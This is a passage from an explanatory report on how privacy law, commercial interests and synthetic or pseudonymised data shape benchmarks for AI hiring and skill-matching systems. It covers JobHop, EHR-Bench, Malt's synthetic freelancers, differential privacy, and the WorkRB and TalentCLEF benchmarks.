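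The judgment also preserved the original holder's duties. The Board's duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify them later. An employer that wants to share old applications therefore has to consider what its privacy notice told applicants at the time, and few notices will have mentioned a research benchmark.

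Recruiters have privacy interests too. The Court said that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it. By that reasoning, a recruiter's comment on a candidate is arguably information about both of them, so removing the candidate's identity may not be enough to anonymize the comment.

These rules could change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. The EU's member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not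 yet settled its own position, so the existing law still applied.

### How far do the research exemptions go?

The GDPR restricts scientific research less than most other reuse of personal data. It treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected. It also allows longer storage, and national law can permit research on special categories of personal data. Researchers must still protect the people in the data, for example by pseudonymising it, and must use anonymous data where that would serve as well. A university that receives records also needs its own legal basis for processing them.

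These exemptions make controlled sharing possible, as with JobHop. VDAB masked the résumés before sharing them under a research agreement. The agreement required the Ghent researchers to process everything on their own machines and forbade them to send the text to any outside service. This safeguard is sensible, but it means nobody could use those résumés to test a commercial language model that runs only on its developer's servers.

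Open publication is harder to fit within the exemptions because a publisher cannot check that everyone who downloads the data protects it and uses it for research. The member states' proposal would define scientific research by general principles and add some targeted exemptions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). That definition could settle arguments about whether a company's benchmark counts as research, but it would not make identifiable résumés safe to publish.

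The US has a mix of laws instead of a single equivalent of the GDPR. De Lange and colleagues list California's consumer privacy act, New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools, and federal guidelines on algorithmic hiring. California's law covers job applicants, but exempts de-identified data if the company publicly promises not to re-identify it and binds recipients by contract to the same rules. The contract requirement makes the exemption better suited to sharing with named partners than to anonymous downloads. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish summary results of bias audits, but not the records behind them. A US company with only US applicants is usually freer to share records than a European one.

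### Trade secrets, clients and lawsuits

Johary and colleagues list LinkedIn, the staffing company Randstad and the US careers site Zippia among the sources of career data closed to independent researchers. Privacy may be one reason, but such companies would have other reasons to withhold the data even if every jobseeker agreed to publication.

Hiring records are commercially valuable. A log of the candidates a platform ranked, the profiles recruiters opened and the people they hired would help a rival train a copy of the ranking system. Competitors could use pay records to see what a company offers its staff. In their position on the EU's data rules, the member states also seek stronger protection for trade secrets, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

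Contracts can also prevent sharing. A company that sells recruitment software often handles applications on behalf of employers, and under the GDPR it may then process them only on those employers' instructions. To publish a dataset, it would need permission from every client whose applicants appeared in it, and clients have little to gain by agreeing.

Publishing hiring decisions could also expose a company to legal liability. If the data included applicants' sex or race, anyone, including a rejected applicant's lawyer, could calculate whether the company selected one group less often. The company might not know the answer itself, and may prefer not to find out.

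Outsiders cannot easily tell whether employment records are withheld for privacy or business reasons. The PJB benchmark uses real résumés with names and contact details removed, but Wang and colleagues still restrict it to offline evaluation and internal research, under "internal policies and applicable regulations". Privacy and business concerns probably both explain the restriction.

### Is privacy a convenient excuse?

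Privacy law is probably not always the main reason companies withhold employment records. US career platforms keep their data closed too, even though privacy law is looser there. Public employment services, which have no product to protect, have released some of the largest career datasets from Europe, where the law is strict. Neither fact is conclusive, because large US platforms also have European users and public services have research duties that companies lack.

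The privacy risk depends on what a company publishes. Full résumés with application outcomes are dangerous to publish, for the reasons above. Definitions of a good match, annotation guidelines and scoring code need not contain any personal data, so privacy explains very little of a company's refusal to publish its guidelines. An average score over thousands of queries contains no personal data either, and WorkRB lets a company run its own private tests and report only the scores. A trained model is a less clear case, because it can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

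The risk of re-identification can be real even when a company uses it as an excuse to withhold records for commercial reasons. A publisher that misjudges the risk cannot undo the mistake, and the people harmed are jobseekers, who had no say and may never learn of it.

Data protection law can also give access to records. People have the right to see the data an organisation holds on them, and Uber drivers have used it to defend their rights as workers, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The site also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, according to which the European Commission's proposals are likely to weaken workers' data rights. Assembling a test set from individual requests is slow, but it does not depend on the company's goodwill.

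### Fairness testing needs the data that is missing

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose. An employer that chooses staff without regard to race has no obvious need to ask about it until someone wants to check whether the selection was fair.

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for a job, and a system shortlists 30% of the women and 40% of the men. The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is:

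0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Without the applicants' sex, the records show only that the system shortlisted 350 people out of 1,000. A tester could guess each applicant's sex from the first name. If the guess is wrong for 20% of the women and 20% of the men, each group now contains some members of the other, and the ratio becomes:

(0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40) / (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.32 / 0.38 = 0.84

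The system has treated women exactly as before, but the result has risen above 0.8, the traditional warning line in US employment practice. Such mistakes make two groups look more alike than they are. Guessing also requires names, which a careful publisher removes first, as happened with the résumé-fit dataset that Ul Haq and colleagues used.

Guessing disability from a résumé would be far less reliable, and applicants may not want to disclose a disability before the employer has made a decision. If only 20 applicants out of 1,000 declare one, shortlisting one more of them raises the group's selection rate by five percentage points. A tester would want to combine records from many employers, but members of a small group are the easiest to identify, since a town may have only one deaf accountant.

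### What the EU AI Act permits

van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, treats this as a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The AI Act originally addressed it with an exception, Article 10(5), which let developers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The Act counts AI used in employment as high-risk. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the exception with a broader one, Article 4a. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, such as employers, as well as the developers and users of other AI systems.

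The National Law Review reports that the conditions remain strict, as EU data protection authorities urged in January. A company may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary to correct bias. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, and record why. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control who sees it, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Other parties may not receive or access the data.

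Under Article 4a, a company can test its own system for racial bias, but it cannot give an outside researcher the sensitive data needed to repeat the test. Once the data is deleted, the company cannot repeat the test either. The article does not specify whether an auditor working for the company counts as another party.

Article 4a also states that its new permission for employers creates no obligation to check for bias. Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, and the main rules for hiring systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

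Sex and age are not special categories, so the conditions in Article 4a do not apply to them. A company can share them for a bias test if it follows the GDPR's ordinary rules. Outside researchers may therefore find it easier to study whether a system disadvantages women than whether it disadvantages disabled applicants or ethnic minorities.

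## Can pseudonymised or synthetic records replace the real ones?

Researchers who cannot publish real employment records can remove details from them or invent new records. Either substitute is good enough for some tests. For example, researchers can use a public set of career histories to test whether a system predicts people's next occupation, but not to learn whether a recruiter would have wanted to interview those people.

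### Whole résumés, restricted use

The PJB benchmark stays closest to the original records. Researchers at the recruitment company CareerInternational took advertisements and résumés from its search logs and removed direct identifiers, but kept most of the rest. The résumés contain education, work history, projects and job preferences, and the advertisements give the location, salary range and experience required. One example in the paper names the employer, Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary.

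This detail helps show where a system fails. Wang and colleagues counted how many of four explicit conditions each advertisement set: location, education, salary and years of experience. Adding a reranker to their own retrieval model raised its nDCG from 0.19 to 0.38 on advertisements with fewer than three conditions. On advertisements with three or more conditions and little else to interpret, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.23. Records without salaries and locations would not allow this comparison.

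The drawback is that outsiders may not be able to get the data. PJB's terms restrict it to offline evaluation and internal research, but it is unclear whether "internal" means inside CareerInternational or inside any organisation that obtains the data. The company's own specialised model scored about 0.21 on PJB, while a general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.059. Training on recruitment data probably explains much of that gap, but outsiders would need the résumés to check.

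### Public careers without the résumés

JobHop v2 is public but contains much less about each person. Johary and colleagues started with about 440,000 résumés from VDAB, the Flemish employment service. VDAB had masked rare terms as well as direct identifiers, since an unusual word can also identify someone. Masking rare terms protects specialists, but it probably also hides some of the niche skills that set them apart.

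About 400,000 résumés still had enough text to use. A language model running on a single workstation extracted the jobs, dates and education from each one. A commercial classifier then assigned each job an ESCO occupation, or "unknown" for the 6.9% of jobs where its confidence was too low. The researchers then removed locations and rounded dates to quarters. The public dataset has 355,315 careers and almost two million jobs, with ESCO codes, quarterly dates and five levels of education.

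The careers are real, but the software that extracted them from the résumés made mistakes. On 200 human-annotated résumés, the extractor scored 83.9 out of 100. Different sets of labels for the same résumés agreed with the human ones at 86.6, so the extractor came close to the best score one could expect. The test covered details such as job titles, employers and dates, but not the ESCO codes that the classifier added later.

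Rounding the dates obscures the gaps between jobs as well as the jobs' lengths. If one job ends in the second quarter of 2020 and the next starts in the third, the person may have been out of work for anything from a day to nearly six months, so researchers cannot use the data to test whether a system penalises people for short career gaps. If both dates fall in the same quarter, researchers cannot tell whether the jobs overlapped. When cleaning the data, Johary and colleagues also merged consecutive jobs with the same title and employer if they were no more than a quarter apart, so a seasonal worker who soon returned may appear to have worked without a break.

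JobHop has no locations, so nobody can use it to test whether a recommended job is within commuting distance or whether a system works as well in small towns as in Brussels. Outsiders also cannot test skill extraction on the original résumés, because VDAB shared them only under the research agreement. JobHop has no application outcomes either, so it lacks gold labels for job-person matching.

JobHop v2 does support tests of career prediction. *STEP* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that uses a person's past occupations, the time between jobs and their education to rank all 3,007 ESCO occupations by how likely each is to come next. The model beat the earlier methods it was compared with on JobHop v2 and three other datasets. Dates recorded by quarter are precise enough for this, because the model needs to distinguish a gap of a few months from one of several years. But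 the tests treat whatever job the person took next as the correct answer, and that job may not have been the most suitable one.

Some datasets contain invented text where the real text is missing. Karrierewege, which Johary and colleagues also used, has 568,888 careers from Germany's federal employment agency. The agency had already recorded the occupations as codes, so a language model wrote the job titles and descriptions. The order of the jobs is real, but the text doesn't show how workers, such as those in warehouses, describe their own jobs.

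### A private dataset as a blueprint

The EHR-Bench team used private recruitment data, which it did not publish, to decide the tasks, the list of occupations, the format of the answers and the scoring. Yang and colleagues then built 8,336 public test items to the same specification. About 26% are public records or job advertisements, 45% adapt public data, and 29% are synthetic.

The public records came mainly from a Chinese recruitment competition, whose licence permits reuse. Yang and colleagues also collected advertisements from 13 companies' job boards. GPT-5.6 translated the English ones into Chinese and people proofread the results, so some of the real advertisements are no longer in the employer's own words.

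Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each wrote half of the synthetic résumés. The researchers gave them an occupation and skills suited to it, a level of experience, a city, an industry and an education. Each model then scored the other's résumés from 1 to 5 for realism, consistency and fit with the occupation. If a résumé scored below 4, the model that wrote it had to redo it. Human experts assigned the labels.

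Yang and colleagues also used the private data to set targets for the mix of occupations. To get closer to these targets in one task, they kept only 161 of 735 candidate records. They still missed some targets. For example, technology accounts for 15% of those candidates and 29% of the private ones. About 14% of the public records would have to move to another occupational group for the two mixes to match.

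Anyone can use the result, so it is a good compromise for a company that cannot share its records. However, outsiders have to trust the researchers' description of the private data.

### People built from statistics

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* goes further and publishes no real records. Researchers at Malt, a French platform for freelancers, began with 660,000 freelancer profiles and 124,000 past projects. They grouped similar job titles into 134 occupations and calculated which skills were unusually common in each. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate typical tasks and projects for every occupation and level of experience.

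To create a freelancer, the software picks one to three occupations, a level of experience, career aims and a tone of voice. It then adds four to nine past projects that suit those choices. If the freelancer wants stability, for instance, 70% of the projects last more than six months. Gemini turns this into a profile, sometimes with deliberate typing errors. The clients' project briefs come from the same lists of tasks and skills.

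A smaller Gemini model graded all 4,019 profiles against each of 200 briefs and 200 short searches, producing 1,607,600 grades. No real platform has labels this complete. The dataset's licence lets anyone use it, including companies.

Invented people also allow cleaner tests of bias. Malt's researchers made 669 copies of profiles in five languages, changing only the words that indicate gender, and compared each copy's rank with the original's. In French, one model ranked the two versions 525 places apart on average, usually with the masculine version higher. Most of these shifts were too far down the list for a recruiter to notice, but the model often put only one of the two versions in its top ten. The test covers grammatical gender but not names or career breaks.

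The synthetic profiles are less varied than the real ones. They use about 22,000 different words, compared with 33,000 in an equally large sample from the platform. They are also longer but have fewer paragraphs. The average number of emojis is the same, 0.29, but matching one statistic does not make a profile realistic. The dataset also covers only 134 occupations, mostly white-collar technology work in Europe, so it is of little use for testing how a system would treat a bricklayer.

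JobSkape, a framework from 2024, starts from skills instead of people. A language model writes job-advertisement sentences around chosen ESCO skills, so the developers know the intended answers in advance. The resulting dataset, SkillSkape, is one of the five test sets in the WorkRB Challenge. Veys and colleagues report that its published test split covers 455 skills in 1,272 sentences, with an average of 2.6 labels per sentence. The challenge's LLM judge found about ten times as many acceptable skills per sentence, so the intended skills are not the only right answers.

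### What differential privacy guarantees

A synthetic record can still leak information about a real person. If only one freelancer in the source data combines Icelandic translation with submarine welding, a synthetic profile with the same combination may describe that person, even after the source records are deleted.

Differential privacy limits this risk mathematically. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness and turns source records into published data. Take two versions of the source, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs and whichever version comes first:

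Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

In differential privacy, the number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. When ε is close to 0, the published data would have looked almost the same without any one person's record. If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that someone's résumé is in the source, the published data can raise that to at most 73% with an ε of 1, but to as much as 99.995% with an ε of 10. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little unless the publisher states ε.

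One way to create such data is to add random noise to the statistics and give the generator only the noisy versions. Suppose that a publisher counts how many people have each skill, and each person can list up to 20. Adding or removing one person changes the counts by at most 20 in total. With an ε of 1, the standard method then typically shifts each count up or down by about 28. A skill with 5,000 users is hardly affected, but one with 10 may disappear or seem several times as common. The noise therefore distorts the data most for rare skills, which are also where a matching system most needs testing.

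Another way is to train the generator on real résumés while limiting each one's influence and adding noise at every training step. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bruera, Alda and Di Cerbo on generating realistic CVs under differential privacy.

Once the statistics or the generator are protected, everything made from them has the same protection, as long as nobody consults the real records again. But the guarantee covers only what the procedure took from those records, so a language model could still reproduce any résumés it memorised from the web during its original training. If someone has three résumés in the source, the publisher must treat all three as one record, or the protection will be weaker than the stated ε. The guarantee also doesn't make the data realistic or hide facts about groups, so a company could still reveal that it pays its warehouse staff badly.

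Malt's researchers relied on aggregation instead, basing their synthetic profiles only on groups of job titles, skill frequencies and broad attributes. It is hard to see how anyone would recover a particular freelancer from 134 broad occupations, but without added noise there is no ε to bound the risk.

### Do synthetic records put systems in the right order?

Malt's researchers tested their data by training a model on it. They took one embedding model, fine-tuned it on either synthetic or real records, and tested both versions on real interactions from the platform. The original model had an nDCG of 0.42. Training on synthetic records raised this to 0.54, and training on real ones to 0.57, so the synthetic records provided 80% of the improvement:

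(0.54 − 0.42) / (0.57 − 0.42) = 0.80

This is good evidence that the records are useful for training, at least for one model, but weaker evidence that they make a good test. Before any fine-tuning, the same model scored 0.72 on the synthetic project briefs and 0.42 on real interactions. An employer who saw only the first score would expect too much, although the gap does not measure how realistic the briefs are, because the two tests have different labels and candidates.

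Inflated scores would not matter much if the test still ranked systems correctly. EHR-Bench allows a rough check of this because Yang and colleagues report scores separately for different kinds of records. The last column below, calculated from those scores, shows the correlation between the 12 models' rankings on each kind. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

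| Task | Scores on public or adapted records | Scores on synthetic records | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a candidate's occupation | 38–45 | 85–99 | −0.18 |
| Analyse whether a person fits a job | 28–59 | 47–77 | 0.36 |
| Decide whether two candidates are similar | 54–69 | 54–75 | 0.43 |
| Decide whether two jobs are similar | 72–75 | 90–99 | −0.55 |
| Decide whether two résumés belong to one person | 96–100 | 68–96 | 0.66 |

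Models ranked differently on synthetic and public records. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for first place at classifying synthetic candidates but came tenth on public ones. In the job similarity task, the models that did best on one kind of record tended to do worst on the other.

Invented text is only one possible reason for the difference. The synthetic résumés in the classification task had a median length of 979 characters, compared with 219 for the public profiles, so the models had much more text to use. In some tasks, the labels also came from different sources. Chance plays a part too, because only 91 public profiles were available for classification and the 12 models scored within about six points of each other. Synthetic records are not always easier, since recognising that two résumés came from the same person was harder with them.

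Yang and colleagues also ran five of the models on private data. On EHR-Bench's entirely synthetic task of ranking jobs for a candidate, these models scored between 87 and 96, but they scored only 61 to 63 on the private version with real candidates. The real lists should have been easier to rank because they averaged six jobs instead of eight. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two versions was just 0.30, although five models are too few for a precise estimate.

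The most likely explanation is that the two versions define a correct answer differently. In the synthetic version, the correct job is one the researchers designed to suit the candidate, while in the private version it is the job the candidate applied for. A designed match often shares words with the résumé, which is why simple word matching does so well on the synthetic task. Real applicants may care more about pay, location or having a friend who works there.

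Synthetic data looks more promising for skill extraction. The WorkRB Challenge tested the same systems on SkillSkape, which consists of synthetic sentences, and on three sets of vacancy sentences, using the same list of skills and the same LLM judge. Among the ten best teams, the rank correlation between SkillSkape and the average of the other three sets was 0.74. The four baselines finished in the same order on both. The correlation may slightly overstate the agreement, because SkillSkape counted towards the overall score used to select the top ten. Still, the results suggest that synthetic sentences can replace real ones better than synthetic careers can replace real careers. A sentence has to express only a few skills, whereas a career also reflects what the person wanted and who would hire them.

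SkillSkape still inflates some systems' scores. The ten best teams averaged 0.846 on it and 0.811 on the other sentences, while BM25 scored lower on it, at 0.172 against 0.231. This is plausibly because the synthetic sentences express skills clearly without naming them, which suits language models and makes word matching harder. Testing only on SkillSkape would exaggerate the gap between the two methods.

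Silchenko, who won the challenge, also used a language model to write new training queries in the style of the House test set. These were easier than the real ones, and adding them lowered the system's score by 0.0094, whereas each doubling of the real labelled data had raised it by about 0.013. Silchenko left them out. Veys and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch in content rather than badly written queries. This is consistent with Malt's result, because Malt started with a general-purpose model that had much to learn about freelancers, while Silchenko's system was already very good and had little to gain from easy examples.

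### When a language model reads another's writing

A language model tends to write the phrases to which it assigns the highest probability. If it later has to match a résumé written by itself or a similar model, the résumé may connect job titles, tasks and skills in the same way the model would. A high score might then reflect familiarity with the style rather than skill at matching people to jobs.

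Yang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the two models that wrote EHR-Bench's résumés. On the synthetic records, GPT-5.6 came first or tied for first in two of five tasks, and Claude Opus 5 came first in another. But they came tenth and last at judging whether two candidates were similar.

This check would miss a moderate effect, because the published records do not show which model wrote which résumé. Suppose that the two writers, A and B, scored as follows:

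| | Résumés by A | Résumés by B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 84 | 87 |
| Model B | 87 | 86 | 86.5 |

The averages are almost equal, but A scores three points higher than B on résumés A wrote and two points lower on résumés B wrote. Only the middle two columns show this difference. Recording the writer of each résumé would take almost no effort and let any outsider run this test.

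Labels made by a language model can cause a similar problem. Johary and colleagues scored five extractors against three sets of labels: the human ones, the human ones as revised by Claude, and a set Claude made independently. Every extractor scored higher at each step, and the best one's score rose from 83.9 to 86.2 and then 88.0. Some of the rise probably reflects Claude's greater consistency, since the human annotators had followed different conventions. But Johary and colleagues warn that Claude may also share tendencies with the extractors, which are language models too.

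Malt's dataset combines both risks, because Gemini models wrote the profiles and the briefs and then graded how well they matched. On the 80 pairs that people also graded, Gemini's grades agreed with theirs about as well as people's grades agreed with each other, but those pairs were all synthetic. None of the 11 embedding models in the paper is a Gemini model, so the published ranking does not give Gemini an advantage on text and grades it produced itself. A Gemini-based system tested on the dataset later could have that advantage.

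## How does a shared, modular benchmark work?

Malt's 4,019 synthetic freelancers are now part of WorkRB, a free software package that also contains the MELO crosswalk tests and skill extraction datasets such as House. The package is modular, so users can add or replace a dataset, a model or a scoring formula without changing the rest. When the package launched in December 2025, *Introducing WorkRB* (De Lange, 2025) attributed the field's slow progress to scarce and scattered public data. TalentCLEF, which began the same year, runs as a competition instead.

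### Turning every task into a ranking

WorkRB stores each ranking test as three lists: the queries, the targets, and the positions of the correct targets for each query. A model scores every target for every query, and WorkRB sorts the targets by score. Skill extraction fits this format if the query is a sentence and the targets are ESCO's skills. So does normalisation, where the query might be "Data Analyst (Leeds, hybrid)" and the targets are ESCO's occupations. The same code can therefore score all 13 tasks that De Lange and colleagues describe, which fall into seven groups:

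| Task group | What the system ranks | Queries × targets |
|---|---|---|
| Skill recommendation | ESCO skills for an occupation | 3,039 × 13,939 |
| Occupation recommendation | ESCO occupations for a skill | 13,492 × 3,039 |
| Similar items | Job titles or skills close in meaning | Titles: 105 × 2,619; skills: 900 × 2,648 |
| Candidate recommendation | Freelancers for a project brief or a short search | 200 × 4,019 for each |
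| Job normalisation | ESCO occupations for a job title | JobBERT: 15,463 × 2,942; MELO: up to 4,438 × 150,140 |
| Skill normalisation | ESCO skills for another wording | ESCO: 72,008 × 13,939; MELS: up to 4,381 × 100,273 |
| Skill extraction | ESCO skills for a sentence | House: 262, Tech: 338, SkillSkape: 1,191, each × 13,891 |

MELS is the equivalent of MELO for skills, with eight datasets that link national taxonomies to ESCO.

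The ranking format always puts some target first, even when none is correct. For example, the line about 28 days' leave in the data analyst's advertisement contains no skill, but a ranking model would still rank some skill first for it. Average precision is undefined for a query with no correct answers, because its formula divides by the number of correct answers. These tests therefore cannot show whether a system can correctly return nothing.

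### Taxonomies, models and averages

For a test built on ESCO, the user chooses a version and a language, and WorkRB loads the list for that version and language. It handles query and target languages separately, so a user can test French queries against French or English targets.

A model needs only one function, which takes queries and targets and returns scores. WorkRB supplies that function for any embedding model in a widely used format, for BM25 and two other text-matching methods, and for a random ranking as a baseline. The version in the paper focuses on single-stage models, so a developer with a reranker or a large language model would have to write the connecting code.

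WorkRB then averages the scores in steps. Job normalisation, for example, has 48 MELO datasets and 24 language versions of the JobBERT test. For the paper's multilingual results, WorkRB averages the 48 into one score and the 24 into another, and the mean of those two is the score for the group. The seven groups count equally, so BM25's overall MAP, on a scale of 100, is:

(2.9 + 6.1 + 11.0 + 27.5 + 2.5 + 47.4 + 5.5) / 7 = 14.7

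If a run also includes classification tasks, WorkRB averages those separately and takes the mean of the two types of task.

De Lange and colleagues tested some models on 271 datasets in many languages:

| Task group | Random | BM25 | Qwen3-Embed | JobBERT-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill recommendation | 0.4 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| Occupation recommendation | 0.6 | 6.1 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| Similar items | 0.7 | 11.0 | 26.3 | 30.6 |
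| Candidate recommendation | 8.2 | 27.5 | 50.4 | 43.4 |
| Job normalisation | 0.3 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 25.6 |
| Skill normalisation | 0.1 | 47.4 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Skill extraction | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16.9 | 16.6 |
| All | 1.5 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 29.8 |

JobBERT-v3, which is specialised for labour-market text, has the highest overall score, mainly because it scores twice as high as the general-purpose Qwen3-Embed on job normalisation. But Qwen3-Embed scores seven points higher on candidate ranking. An employer choosing a model to rank candidates should therefore use the candidate-ranking score instead of the total.

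They tested three more models on the 12 English datasets only. These scores are higher, but the tests are different, so they cannot be set against the ones above:

| Task group | ConTeXT-match | JobBERT-v2 | CurriculumMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill recommendation | 14.6 | 15.4 | 15.8 |
| Occupation recommendation | 32.2 | 33.2 | 34.1 |
| Similar items | 31.8 | 37.4 | 34.4 |
| Candidate recommendation | 54.5 | 56.8 | 52.1 |
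| Job normalisation | 36.7 | 38.9 | 36.7 |
| Skill normalisation | 86.8 | 83.2 | 88.2 |
| Skill extraction | 46.7 | 27.5 | 47.3 |
| All | 43.3 | 41.8 | 44.1 |

JobBERT-v2 is the best model here at ranking candidates, but it has the lowest total because it is about 20 points behind on skill extraction.

### Which WorkRB?

WorkRB keeps growing. An early copy of De Lange and colleagues' repository lists eight tasks. The paper describes version 0.5.1, which has 13 ranking tasks. The current release, 0.6.0, has 19 ranking tasks and one classification task. The number of skill extraction tasks has risen from three in the paper to eight, so each one now counts for less in that group's average.

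Four of the new tasks use graded labels, in English only. Their listed sizes add up to 286 queries, the same number as in the WorkRB Challenge's validation set, so they seem to be the challenge's practice questions. For these tasks, WorkRB calculates nDCG with the exponential formula. MAP still requires each answer to be either right or wrong, so by default any grade above zero counts as right, though a task can set a stricter threshold.

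WorkRB's scores also depend on how it averages results. By default, the current release leaves out any dataset whose queries and targets are in different languages, such as MELO's Swedish job titles with English targets, but the multilingual scores in the paper include those datasets. Someone who installs WorkRB today and runs JobBERT-v3 with the default settings should therefore not expect to get 29.8, even if the run works correctly.

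A WorkRB score is meaningful only when reported with the release number, tasks, languages and averaging method. WorkRB saves each run's settings in a file, so reporting them takes little effort. It can also store the model's score for every query-target pair. If a later release adds an evaluation formula, users can apply it to the stored scores without running the model again. WorkRB rejects stored scores if the dataset has since changed shape.

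### Adding a private test

An employer can turn its own records into a WorkRB task by writing a short piece of code that loads them in the standard format. WorkRB's contribution guide asks for the same three lists as in the public tasks. For a tiny test with two old vacancies and three résumés, they might look like this:

| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Queries | "Data analyst, Leeds…"; "Payroll officer, York…" |
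| Targets | résumé A; résumé B; résumé C |
| Correct positions | [0, 2]; [1] |

WorkRB uses Python, which counts from zero, so A and C are correct for the analyst's job and B is correct for the payroll job. Suppose a model ranks the candidates A, B, C for the analyst's job and B, A, C for the payroll job. Its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, for the analyst's job and 1 for the payroll job, so its MAP is 0.92. The employer can add grades if some candidates were better than others.

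After registering the task, the employer can run it on its own computers alongside the public tasks, with the same scoring code. It helps to include BM25 and the random ranking for comparison, because with three résumés even a random order gets a high score. Without them, the employer might think a score of 0.92 means the system ranks well.

Running the code locally does not guarantee that the records stay private. If the employer tests a model hosted on the model developer's servers, WorkRB will send the résumés there. The file of stored scores could also expose records. According to De Lange and colleagues' documentation, it includes the text of the first and last query and the first and last target. An employer who shared that file with a researcher, thinking it contained only numbers, could be sharing two résumés. WorkRB creates the file only if the user asks for it.

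### How much can an outsider compare?

If two developers use the same release and settings on the public tasks, they use the same queries, targets, labels and formulas, and anyone with access to their models can repeat the test. On a private task, the employer can compare models with each other, which is what it needs to do before buying one.

Even if two employers calculate MAP with the same formula, their private scores are not comparable, because the employers may define a good match differently or have different numbers of applicants per job.

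An outsider also has to take private scores on trust. The results are in a text file that anyone can edit. Even an accurate file does not show whether the records are typical of the employer's vacancies, whether the labels are sensible, or whether the vendor trained its model on the same applicants. The employer may also have run several private tests and published only the best result. The employer could remove some of these doubts by publishing its definition of a correct match, the number of queries and targets, and the scores of BM25 and the random ranking.

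### The case for sharing

De Lange and colleagues give four main reasons for a shared benchmark. The most convincing is that it makes studies easier to compare, since they otherwise differ in so many choices. The work it saves is almost as strong a reason. Without WorkRB, each research group has to prepare the data, choose the measures and write the scoring code for every task, and mistakes in that code are hard for others to find.

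Because ESCO exists in up to 28 languages, WorkRB can test models in languages for which nobody has built a dataset. But many of those tests use the same links between occupations and skills with translated names. A good score in Bulgarian shows that a model can handle ESCO's Bulgarian names, which may not be the words Bulgarian jobseekers use in their résumés.

The last reason is legal compliance. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring, to meet accuracy and transparency standards and undergo a conformity assessment. De Lange and colleagues argue that open benchmarks help because anyone can verify the results, and they note that the European Commission encourages benchmarks for measuring accuracy. They also note that developers must address risks to dignity, autonomy and non-discrimination, which are difficult to express as a score. None of the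 standard measures in the current release compares how a system treats different groups of people, so a WorkRB score can support a claim about accuracy but provides very little evidence about discrimination.

One of the paper's authors works for the World Association of Public Employment Services, which has 74 members. These services may benefit more than most from a free test, since many have to choose software without their own research team.

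### TalentCLEF's competition model

TalentCLEF is part of CLEF, a European conference that runs competitions for search and language software. Its organisers publish the test questions but withhold the answers. Entrants run their systems on their own computers and upload ranked lists to the website Codabench, which scores them. TalentCLEF (2026) released the 2026 test set this way, with folders of vacancies and résumés but no answer file. The practice data, called the development set, came with answers.

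| | WorkRB | TalentCLEF |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The user | The entrant |
| Who has the test answers | Everyone, for public tasks | The organisers |
| Who calculates the score | The user | The competition's website |
| What a system must provide | A score for every target | A ranked list |

Hiding the answers makes it harder to cheat or to train on the test by accident. In 2025, the organisers also hid which questions counted. According to Zhang and van der Goot (2025), in *NLPnorth @ TalentCLEF 2025*, entrants received 5,000 job titles but were scored on only about 100 per language. A competition can also accept any kind of system, because the organisers need only its final list.

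The disadvantage is that entrants cannot check the answers or find out why they lost points. All of Zhang and van der Goot's models scored lower on the test than on the practice data. They considered overfitting, but also found that about 20% of the job titles in one of the two sets appeared in the training data, compared with almost none in the other. They could not determine the cause, and wrote that they hoped the organisers would explain how they had made the data.

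Shared benchmarks and competitions work well together. WorkRB's job title test almost certainly uses the same data as TalentCLEF's 2025 practice set, since both have 105 English queries and 2,619 targets. The WorkRB Challenge combined WorkRB's scoring code with a competition on Codabench.

### 2025: real job titles

The 2025 data came from real job applications. In *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025*, Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) describe grouping vacancies by similarity and sampling from different groups to cover many industries. For each vacancy, they selected some of the applicants and kept only each person's most recent job title. The main task was to rank these titles by how well they matched the vacancy's title.

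The benchmark's job titles leave out company names, places and job codes, so "CLOSED - Clinical Trial Manager - Remote" became "Clinical Trial Manager", but they keep spelling mistakes. An applicant's job title did not count as a correct answer just because that person had applied. Annotators judged each title and often had to look things up, since an "OAE Evaluator", for instance, might test people's hearing or assess educational qualifications. A review then changed 28.4% of the initial matches, most of them from a single annotator. Professional linguists translated the English titles into Spanish, German and Chinese.

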